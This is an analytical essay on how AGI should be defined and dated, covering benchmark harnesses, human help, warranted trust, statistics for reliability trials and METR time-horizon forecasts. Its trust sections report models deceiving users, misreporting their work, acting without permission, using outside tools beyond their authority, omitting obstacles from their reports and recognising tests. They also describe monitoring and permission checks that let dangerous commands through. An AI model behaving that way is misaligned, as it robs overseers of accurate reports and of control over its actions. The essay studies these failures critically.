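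When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games that it keeps from the public. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

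| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures that people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal settings the gap is between 36 and 81 points. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes, Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. Keeping its earlier work helped Astra more than thinking harder did. (I'd be wary of the smaller differences, because ARC Prize doesn't average scores over several runs.)

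Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with those of other companies' models, or with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Many reports instead compare that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which makes a change of harness look like progress in the model. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it.

For a comparison with people, the 99.9% seems fairer to me because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. They had no scratch pad, so the adapter may give Astra a more exact record than they had, but that distorts the comparison much less than making Astra forget its reasoning after every move. Astra's lead over the median human in number of actions, on 96% of levels, also comes from the adapter.

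ARC Prize also tested Astra with the ability to write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter. Giving the testers laptops would make the rules equal, but few people could write a maze solver in the 20 minutes or so they had for each game.

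### Preparation for the test

Neither of Astra's scores shows how much its developers had prepared it for games of this type. A company can keep its model away from the private games and still train it on thousands of imitations of them. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect that something similar happened with the earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers that the ARC puzzles use for them, although its instructions didn't mention ARC or the numbering.

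A more recent example is Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, when the previous record was 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

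General practice with puzzle games is fair, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games too. But a score from a familiar genre gives a forecaster only weak evidence about whether a system can cope with an unfamiliar task. The obvious check is a second test in a different format.

### How much people still help

Agents doing real work still get a good deal of human steering. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes these hours as the time a person would need, while Fortune (2026) describes them as the time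 the agents took. If Fortune is right, a six-hour task could be much longer by METR's measure.

We can't work out the unaided success rate from a figure like this. Suppose a system completes 60% of its tasks, and people intervene in half of those successes. Its unaided success rate could be anywhere from 30%, if every intervention was essential, to 60%, if none was. A researcher counts as intervening whether she asks for a different chart or finds the bug that had stopped all progress.

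People also help before the task begins, by deciding what to do. Fortune reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers hand over, and that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but people supervised that work too, so Claude did not do it unaided.

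A human intern also works under direction, and her supervisor would probably step in at least once during an eight-hour task. The intervention count would be much more informative if compared with the count for new graduates doing similar work.

### A wording that a forecaster could use

A forecasting question could define "unaided" as follows. A system completes a task unaided if it meets all five conditions:

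1. **Instructions.** The system gets the same written instructions as the people in the comparison group. During the task, a person may answer its questions about what the client wants, but may not suggest a method, supply part of the solution or comment on whether the work is correct. The people get answers on the same terms.
2. **No steering or selection.** Nobody corrects, redirects or restarts the system, and the first result it submits is the one that counts.
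3. **Tools.** The system and the people may use the same kinds of tools, except that neither may get another person to do any of the work, and the people may not use AI.
4. **Memory and harness.** The system may use any memory and supporting software that its developer offers to all customers for general use. The tester fixes and publishes the set-up before the test, and nobody adapts it to the tasks.
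5. **Preparation.** The tasks are private, and the system must also meet the required standard on a second private test, in a format that nobody published before the system's release.

Giving permission doesn't count as help, so a person who only approves or refuses a payment hasn't helped with the task. The first condition can also be disputed, because a good answer about what the client wants can contain a hint. Publishing the questions and answers would let others judge whether they did.

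Wording can change a forecast even when everyone agrees on the test results. Suppose a question asked when a system would first score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 unaided. Astra fell well short in September 2026 if "unaided" means using the standard harness, but it passed if the term allows general memory features. Under the five conditions above, the adapter score would be acceptable, but the question would stay open until Astra also did well on a new test in an unfamiliar format.

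## Trust: when people would let the system act alone

A system could pass a test of unaided work and still be one that no sensible employer would leave alone with the company's bank account. The case for excluding such a system from the definition of AGI runs as follows:

1. People use the term AGI to mark a system that can take a person's place.
2. Taking a person's place means acting without someone checking each step.
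3. People let a system act unchecked only if they trust it.
4. So a system that people don't trust is not yet AGI.

The first premise fits definitions based on paid work, such as Nilsson's and OpenAI's. Definitions based on mental abilities or on learning don't require the system to replace anyone, so people who prefer them can reject the argument at its first premise.

The second premise is right if we take "each step" literally. Managers read their employees' reports and auditors sample the accounts, but neither checks every step of the work. Suppose a system takes an hour to draft a contract that would take a lawyer eight hours, and she then spends six hours checking every clause. She has saved two hours, but the firm still needs her. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risk grows as users give up control, so people should never build a system that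 acts entirely alone. If so, that is a reason not to build AGI in this sense, but it doesn't change what taking a person's place involves.

### How much people already delegate

The third premise misdescribes how people behave, because many users let AI agents act unchecked with little evidence that they should.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.)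 Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who didn't trust the agent had probably given up before their 750th session, so part of the increase in automatic approval may come from their leaving.

The same study suggests that growing ability is not the only reason people delegate more. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, then declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic calls the gap between what models could handle alone and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". It contrasts a 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

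This comparison is weak evidence that users are too cautious. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure doesn't measure how long a model runs, and METR tests models where mistakes have no real consequences. The figure is also for a 50% success rate, and it is reasonable for a user not to want to hand over a job at those odds.

Most of what people delegate is also fairly safe. Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and could not see any checks made outside the data. Letting an agent edit a file that the user can restore with one command takes much less trust than letting it pay suppliers.

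Approval prompts don't show that people are paying attention, either. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

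The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, and the experiment may overstate how careless people are. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, finds it entirely believable that people stop reading the requests, but points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic has made the check the default, so many users will now let the agent work without their approval because they never changed a setting.

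We can repair the third premise by turning it into a claim about what people should do: they should let a system act unchecked only if the evidence justifies trusting it. The conclusion then becomes that a system is not AGI until trust in it is justified, whether or not its users trust it.

### Felt trust, warranted trust and permission

Three things that people call trust can come apart:

- **Felt trust** is a person's confidence that the system will do what she wants.
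- **Warranted trust** is the confidence that the evidence about the system's ability and conduct justifies.
- **Permission** is a decision by a government, a company or another organisation that the system may act.

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The finance director trusts the agent because its summaries are clear and confident, but she has never compared them with the bank statements, so her trust is unwarranted. If an auditor then checks several thousand payments and finds nothing wrong, her trust becomes warranted, at least for payments of that kind. The firm's insurer might still require a human signature on every transfer, in which case the agent deserves trust but lacks permission to act alone. Another firm might give a worse agent full access because competing firms have done so.

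In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the organisational psychologists Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman define trust as willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not you can monitor or control that person. Checking every step is therefore a substitute for trust. They name three qualities that make a person trustworthy, which are a useful guide to what the evidence should cover. Ability is competence in the relevant area, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person giving the trust, and integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable.

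Ability and integrity are fairly easy to apply to machines because we can observe whether a system pays the right amount, stays within its spending limit and reports its work truthfully. Benevolence is harder because it is a motive, and people disagree about whether AI systems have motives. A definition based on conduct can avoid that dispute. An agent that chooses a worse supplier because its developer earns a commission isn't serving the user's interests, whether or not it has motives.

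John Lee and Katrina See (2004) adapted these ideas to machines in *Trust in Automation*. They use "calibration" to mean how well people's trust matches what a machine can do. People who trust a machine too much use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little don't use it where it would work. They use "resolution" to mean how finely trust responds to differences in capability. If a user is equally comfortable with an agent that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 99.9%, her trust has poor resolution, even if it suits one of them. Trust should also be specific to the task, so a user who has learned to trust an agent with invoices shouldn't trust it with contracts for that reason alone.

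Defining AGI by trust requires people to trust the system across a broad range of tasks. Evidence from programming, which made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, can't establish that.

### Autonomy in "Levels of AGI" and in OpenAI's charter

Morris and colleagues use performance levels that run from Emerging to Superhuman. Their separate autonomy scale has six levels, which describe how people and an AI system divide the work. The last column of the table gives the performance level at which they think a general system is likely to make each arrangement workable.

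| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | a person does everything | sketching with pencil and paper | – |
| 1, Tool | a person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | checking grammar | narrow AI is enough |
| 2, Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | summarising a set of documents | Emerging |
| 3, Collaborator | a person and AI agree on goals and share tasks as equals | training at chess with a chess program | Competent |
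| 4, Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks | advancing scientific discovery | Expert |
| 5, Agent | AI acts fully autonomously | a personal assistant that works alone | Exceptional |

In this scheme, better performance "unlocks" higher autonomy, but people might still prefer to do the job themselves. After fully self-driving cars become available, for example, people might drive an ordinary car to teach a learner, to hold a driving test, for fun, or because bad weather has made the sensors unreliable. The same system could also work alone in one setting and under close supervision in another. If autonomy were part of its AGI level, the level would change every time the system moved between those settings.

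A related principle of theirs is that a definition should depend on a system's potential, not on whether anyone has deployed it. They worry that requiring deployment would bring in legal, social and ethical obstacles unrelated to what the system can do. This is a good reason to keep permission out of the definition, but a much weaker reason to leave out warranted trust, because a system can deserve trust before anyone deploys it.

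Morris and colleagues also reintroduce part of the trust condition. They include knowing when to ask a person for help among the abilities a system needs to be general. They assume that a system at autonomy level 5 acts as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. So they expect a fully autonomous system to be trustworthy, though they don't specify how anyone would establish that.

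*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a different scale, based on the user's role. When the user is a "collaborator", she can take over the agent's work at any point. When she is a "consultant", the agent plans and does most of the work, and she can ask for changes but doesn't take control. In "Levels of AGI", the AI is the consultant, so the same word describes a fairly dependent agent there rather than a fairly independent one. The user-based scale makes it easier to see what the user gives up at each step, which a trust condition has to justify.

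The definition in OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". This could mean that the system can work without help, that people permit it to, or that it tends to carry on without asking. A system could be autonomous in any of these senses without deserving trust. In the same charter, OpenAI also promises to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and the word "safe" would be unnecessary if the company thought AGI was safe by definition.

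### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of ability without trust. The company had planned to release it in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, as a model that could handle more complex tasks without human help. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

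The model had two main faults, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

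These are failures of integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense, and the model had them despite being more capable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it had improved at complex tasks and at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. The improvement and the failures may be connected, because a model that has learned to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said everything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

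This fault would hardly have counted against the model under the charter's wording, and a careless reader might even have counted it as autonomy. But a new employee who contacted outside firms without permission and then reported it inaccurately would lose her manager's trust, however good her work was.

The case also shows that permission differs from warranted trust. OpenAI withheld permission from GPT-6.1 Astra and, nearly two months later, gave it to another version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI had faulted the earlier model partly for how it described its work to users. But GPT-6.2 Astra has a reporting problem too. OpenAI's safety document, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known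 obstacles when it reports its work. OpenAI is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

Failing to report an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, so OpenAI may have been right to release one model and not the other. But outsiders can't judge that without knowing how often each model did these things on the same tasks. A developer's decision to release a system is therefore poor evidence that the system meets a trust condition.

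### Three thousand tasks without a serious failure

Collecting enough evidence for warranted trust can take a long time. Suppose an employer will let a system work alone only if it fails seriously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. A serious failure here means one that does real damage, such as deleting a customer's records or spending money without authority. It doesn't include cases where the system fails to finish a task and reports that it failed.

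If serious failures occur at a rate *p* and are independent of one another, the chance of completing *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the employer needs a trial so long that a system failing exactly that often would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 tasks without a single serious failure. The number grows in proportion to how rare the failures must be.

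| Serious failures must be rarer than | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence | Clean tasks needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A trial like this can also reject a good system. A system that fails seriously in 1 task in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the employer allows, has a 26% chance of at least one serious failure in 2,995 tasks. The employer could plan a trial that permits one such failure, but that would require about 4,740 tasks.

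How much time this adds depends on the tasks. If the employer runs 100 copies of the system, each doing one day-long task per day, they finish in 30 days. If a person needs an hour to check each result for damage, ten reviewers working eight hours a day need about 38 working days, so the whole trial takes around two months. With month-long tasks, 100 copies working at human speed would need 30 months. Running 3,000 copies at once would cut that to a month, but someone would still have to find 3,000 suitable projects and review the results. At two days per project, the review alone would take one person about 25 years.

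Dishonest reporting makes the trial even longer, so a model like GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to test as well as hard to trust. If the system sometimes hides what it did, and reviewers notice only half of its serious failures, the employer needs about 5,990 tasks in which the reviewers find no serious failures.

The calculation also assumes that the system will behave the same way at work as in the trial. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when someone was testing it, so a clean record in an obvious test is weaker evidence than it looks. The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful, because copies of one model share weaknesses, and a situation missing from the trial could make many of them fail on the same day.

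New versions are a further problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, with the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra between them. A version in a 30-month trial would be out of date long before the trial ended, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that one version's good record doesn't automatically carry over to the next. A developer could keep an old version in service until its trial was complete, but then the trusted system would always be well behind the most capable one.

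An employer can start using an agent sooner if she limits the damage a failure could do. She might let it make payments of up to £100, or let it prepare larger ones for her to approve. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6.2 in its own research. Before using the models more widely inside the company, it improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Such limits justify trust in the whole arrangement while evidence about the system itself accumulates.

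### Is the standard fair, and who sets it?

No employer asks a new graduate to complete 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake before letting her work alone. Employers already know a lot about people in general. They have seen thousands of other graduates, they can ask for references, and they know that she could lose her job or go to prison. One reason to hold a new kind of system to a stricter standard is that most of this evidence is missing. Another is that a fault in a model is more widespread than one person's mistakes, because it appears in every copy.

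Even so, the required failure rate, like the required success rate, should be based on how people in the same job perform. The system should also have only the powers a graduate would have in that job. Hardly any firm lets a 22-year-old graduate move a million pounds without a second signature, so a system can match her without being safe with that power.

Another objection is that trust varies between societies, so the same system could be AGI in one country and not in another. This would be a serious problem if the condition were felt trust, which depends on a country's newspapers and history as well as on the system. Permission would have the same problem, since laws differ. Warranted trust is more stable because the record of a trial is the same everywhere, though countries may still disagree about which failures are serious and how many are tolerable. A definition can deal with this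 by stating the failure rate it allows. People in two countries can then agree that a system meets the condition at 1 in 1,000 and fails it at 1 in 10,000, even if they disagree about which rate the law should require.

Someone must also judge the evidence. Aguilera Briones wants a country to be able to contest, certify and revise a definition of AGI that it imports, which he calls definitional sovereignty. He thinks a criterion is less suitable as a public standard if it comes from an organisation that profits from a particular verdict, though that doesn't make the criterion false. This applies strongly to trust, because the developer usually has the best evidence and the most to gain.

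People tend to trust fluent machines too much, which is a reason to ignore user surveys when judging whether a system meets the condition. People can also trust them too little. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go. A survey of how much users trust a system would combine both kinds of error, and the average might look sensible only because they cancel out.

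The strongest objection to a trust condition is that a capable system may be untrustworthy, and that this is when we most need a word for it. Under such a definition, a system that outperformed every expert but lied to its users would not be AGI. A government that had promised to act when AGI arrived could then wait until the system became safe before responding to the danger. The condition makes sense if AGI is meant to mark the point at which machines can properly take over people's work, but it makes the term useless as a warning.

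The best solution is to give two verdicts. The first would cover ability, including the human standard, the tasks, reliability and help. The second would cover whether the evidence justifies letting the system act alone, with which powers and at what failure rate. A government worried about dangerous systems should act on the first verdict without waiting for the second, but the employer with the bank account needs both.

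## How a threshold becomes a date

When one definition of AGI asks for longer tasks than another, we can calculate how much later its date should be. If METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, doubles every *D* months, it grows from *h*₁ hours to *h*₂ hours in

delay = *D* × log₂(*h*₂/*h*₁)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, or a year at one doubling every four months. Only the ratio matters, so going from 50 hours to 400 also takes a year.

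The table starts from METR's May 2026 result for Claude Mythos Preview, a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success. A working month here is 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year.

| Length of task at 80% success | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week) | 3.7 | 15 months (August 2027) | 26 months (July 2028) |
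| 167 hours (a month) | 5.8 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts of AGI. They assume a constant doubling time and are based mainly on software tasks with clear success criteria.

The same formula can convert other conditions into months of delay. Mythos Preview's horizon at 50% success was at least 16 hours, about five times its horizon at 80%. Requiring 80% instead of 50% therefore delays any given task length by at least nine months at the faster rate and at least sixteen at the slower one. Widening the range of tasks can add a longer delay. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but from very different starting levels. In a field where the horizon is a hundredth as long, systems are 6.6 doublings behind, which is 27 months at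 the faster rate and nearly four years at the slower one. A definition that covers every task isn't met until systems catch up in the slowest field, though a few such fields can be left out if the definition covers only "most" tasks.

### How fast the horizon doubles

Both doubling times in the table are rounded versions of METR's estimates, which depend on where the trend begins. METR published these values for the 50% horizon in January 2026:

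| Trend since | Doubling time | Months from 3.1 hours to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 24 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 |

For the trend since 2023, METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to 13 to 20 months. The estimate also depends on the tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The newer set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of recent models, so the line between them became steeper. (Readers may also meet the four-month figure attached to the wrong data. Newsroom America gives it for METR's original plot, which showed a doubling about every seven months.)

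Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models could cross that range quickly. The trends since 2023 and 2024 both include that crossing, so they may not be a good guide to future progress. But the speed-up doesn't seem to depend on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes that November, so the horizon doubled every 3.7 months when it was already above 30 minutes.

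ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. By the formula, that would shift every date in the first table by about five months at the faster rate or eight at the slower one. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could change too, but he could not test this.

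The illustration also applies METR's published doubling times for the 50% horizon to an 80% starting point. METR considers the two trends very similar, but they can diverge over short periods. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies values from METR's data file, shows the 50% horizon rising from about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70. (The 27 minutes given for Opus 4.5 in an earlier table came from METR's older tasks.) The 95% interval around the 70 minutes runs from 27 to 170, more than two and a half doublings. If the Mythos Preview figure is equally uncertain, error in the starting point alone could move the date by five months either way at the faster rate.

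Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a forecast in January 2026 that provides a useful test of the method. She explained that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Doubling every four months from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours would have given 39 hours in November 2026, and that month Faisal reported that the newest models could finish about a week's work. The close match is partly luck, because METR had added longer tasks, but the four-month doubling clearly predicted better than the 2019 to 2025 trend.

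The dates are later when the horizon is measured on real work. Naam puts the 80% horizon for research inside OpenAI at 16 minutes in October 2026. Reaching 40 hours from there would take 7.2 doublings, which means March 2029 at the faster rate and January 2031 at the slower one. He also argues that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

OpenAI's own figures support both a fast and a slow forecast. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's type of curve through each month's pair of figures, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months,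 and at that rate a 40-hour task is more than eleven years away. The 80% values are weak evidence because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. Still, they suggest that Naam could be right about dependable work even if METR is right about work that succeeds half the time.

The doubling time may not stay constant, either. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but outsiders can't check that number because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind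 it.

If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the horizon would reach 40 hours in 13 months instead of 15, and 167 hours in 18 months instead of 23. The same assumption gives an infinite horizon after 40 months, so it must fail at some point. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its data much better than a steadily shrinking one, but it tested only models released up to March 2025, before the speed-up at Anthropic.

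### When every condition must hold

Under a definition with several conditions, AGI arrives when a system meets the last of them. If a system can do month-long projects in 2028 but people have no good reason to trust it until 2031, it becomes AGI in 2031 by a definition that requires both.

Because forecasters don't know which condition will come last, the median date for meeting both can be later than the median date for either one. Suppose a forecaster gives ability and warranted trust each a 50% chance by 2030. If the two are independent, the chance of both by 2030 is only 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the median date for both is after 2030.

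Correlation changes this. For two conditions with a 50% chance each, the joint probability is

P(both) = 0.25 + 0.25*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between meeting one by the deadline and meeting the other. At a correlation of 0.5 the joint probability is 37.5%, and at a perfect correlation it is 50%, because the two conditions then always succeed or fail together.

Most of the conditions in a definition of AGI are probably positively correlated. More computing power and better training methods should help with reliability, long tasks and unaided work, and a war over chip factories would delay all three. Trust is less certain to improve with them, since GPT-6.1 Astra was better at complex tasks than its predecessor but also more deceptive. If the correlation is negative, the joint probability falls below 25%.

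Requiring more conditions can delay the median date considerably. Suppose the conditions are independent and each has the same chance of being met in any year, with a median wait of four years. The median wait for all of them is then about seven years for two conditions and nearly twelve for five. To forecast an even chance that five independent conditions will all be met by 2030, a forecaster has to give each one about an 87% chance by then. Positive correlation between the conditions would make the median date earlier, but never earlier than the latest of the separate medians.

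Some conditions have to be met in sequence. A trial to measure how often a system fails seriously on month-long projects can't start until a system can do such projects. At the faster rate in the first table, that ability arrives in April 2028. If the employer then needs the 30-month trial described earlier, she has her evidence in October 2030. A shorter trial would bring that date forward, but its length would still be added to the wait for the ability.

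### Extending the ability score

*A Definition of AGI* doesn't use task lengths, so getting a date from its ten-part score requires extrapolating the score itself. GPT-4 scored 27% on its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 57% in August 2025, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, a system would gain the remaining 43 points in another 42 months and reach 100% in early 2029.

The same two sets of scores give very different answers under other methods:

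| What the straight line follows | When it reaches 100% |
|---|---|
| the total | early 2029 |
| Fourati's coherence-adjusted score, from 7% to 24% | 2036 |
| each ability separately, stopping at full marks | never (the total stops at 77%) |
| the lowest of the ten scores | never |

The lowest score gives no date because memory storage was at zero both times, and a line through two zeros stays at zero. Memory retrieval and speed also didn't improve. If all three stay where they are and the other seven abilities reach full marks, the total would be 77%. The line to 2029 assumes that the total keeps rising at the old pace. But 10 of the 30 points gained came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already has full marks, so other abilities would have to improve faster to keep up that pace.

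The coherence-adjusted line shows a more basic problem with extrapolating in straight lines. The average and the adjusted score must reach 100% at the same time, but their straight lines reach it about seven years apart. At least one of the scores therefore cannot keep rising in a straight line, and the data don't show which.

A forecast of "never" is no better than a forecast of 2029. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and GPT-5 improved on three of them, so a score can rise from zero within one or two generations of models. A new kind of memory might raise the storage score from zero to ten in a single release. But the last few points could take longer than the first fifty, because developers tend to solve the easier problems first.

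Two models are too few to show whether progress on the score is speeding up or slowing down, and even small changes in the scoring move the projected date. If GPT-5 is given the 58% it received in the first version of the paper, the line through the total score reaches 100% about two months earlier. A useful extrapolation would need one team to score many models by the same rules, and it would also need a reason to assume that a point in mathematics takes as long to gain as a point in memory.

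### Disagreement over the threshold and over speed

Suppose one forecaster defines AGI as a system that can do week-long tasks and expects the length of tasks AI can do to double every four months. Another requires month-long tasks and expects a doubling every seven months. The first table puts their dates at August 2027 and September 2029, about 25 months apart. People who heard only the dates might think one was an enthusiast and the other a sceptic.

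To find out how much of the gap comes from the definition, the two forecasters can forecast the same threshold. If the first adopts the month-long task, her date moves 8 months later, which leaves 17 months of disagreement about speed. If the second adopts the week-long task, his date moves 14 months earlier, which leaves 11. The two splits differ because the same change of threshold moves a date further when progress is slower, so there is no single correct share of the gap to attribute to the definition.

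Aguilera Briones observes that people often use overlapping evidence to defend both the claim that AGI has arrived and the claim that it is decades away. Differences in threshold explain some of this, but on a steady trend they can't easily explain a gap of decades. Moving from a week-long task to a year-long one takes 5.6 doublings, or a little over three years even at the slower rate. Someone who accepts that rate and still expects AGI in 2050 must either require something the time horizon doesn't measure, such as physical skill or good judgement, or expect the trend to stop.

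Faster progress brings the arrival dates under different definitions closer together. The gap between the week-long and month-long thresholds is about 14 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four, and 4 if it doubles every two. If progress slowed to one doubling a year, the gap would be just over two years. If a speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic carried over to time horizons, the choice of threshold would matter less. Safety trials and changes in the law would speed up much less, so they would account for more of the remaining difference between dates.

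In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared AGI to a region whose borders matter more as one approaches. A driver a thousand miles away can set off without knowing exactly where the region begins, but at twenty miles she needs to know which towns are inside it. The table applies his comparison to the week-long and month-long thresholds, assuming a doubling every seven months.

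| Current time horizon | Wait for a week-long task | Wait for a month-long task | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 79 months | 93 months | 18% |
| 3.1 hours | 26 months | 40 months | 56% |
| 20 hours | 7 months | 21 months | 206% |

The gap is 14 months in every row. When systems could manage only a minute's work, the gap was small compared with the uncertainty about everything else, and people could reasonably talk about AGI without defining it. When systems can manage 20 hours' work, people have half a year to prepare under one definition and nearly two years under the other. Irving's comparison makes it plausible that quarrels over the word mean AGI is near, as some people conclude, but people also quarrel over vague words when nothing is about to happen.

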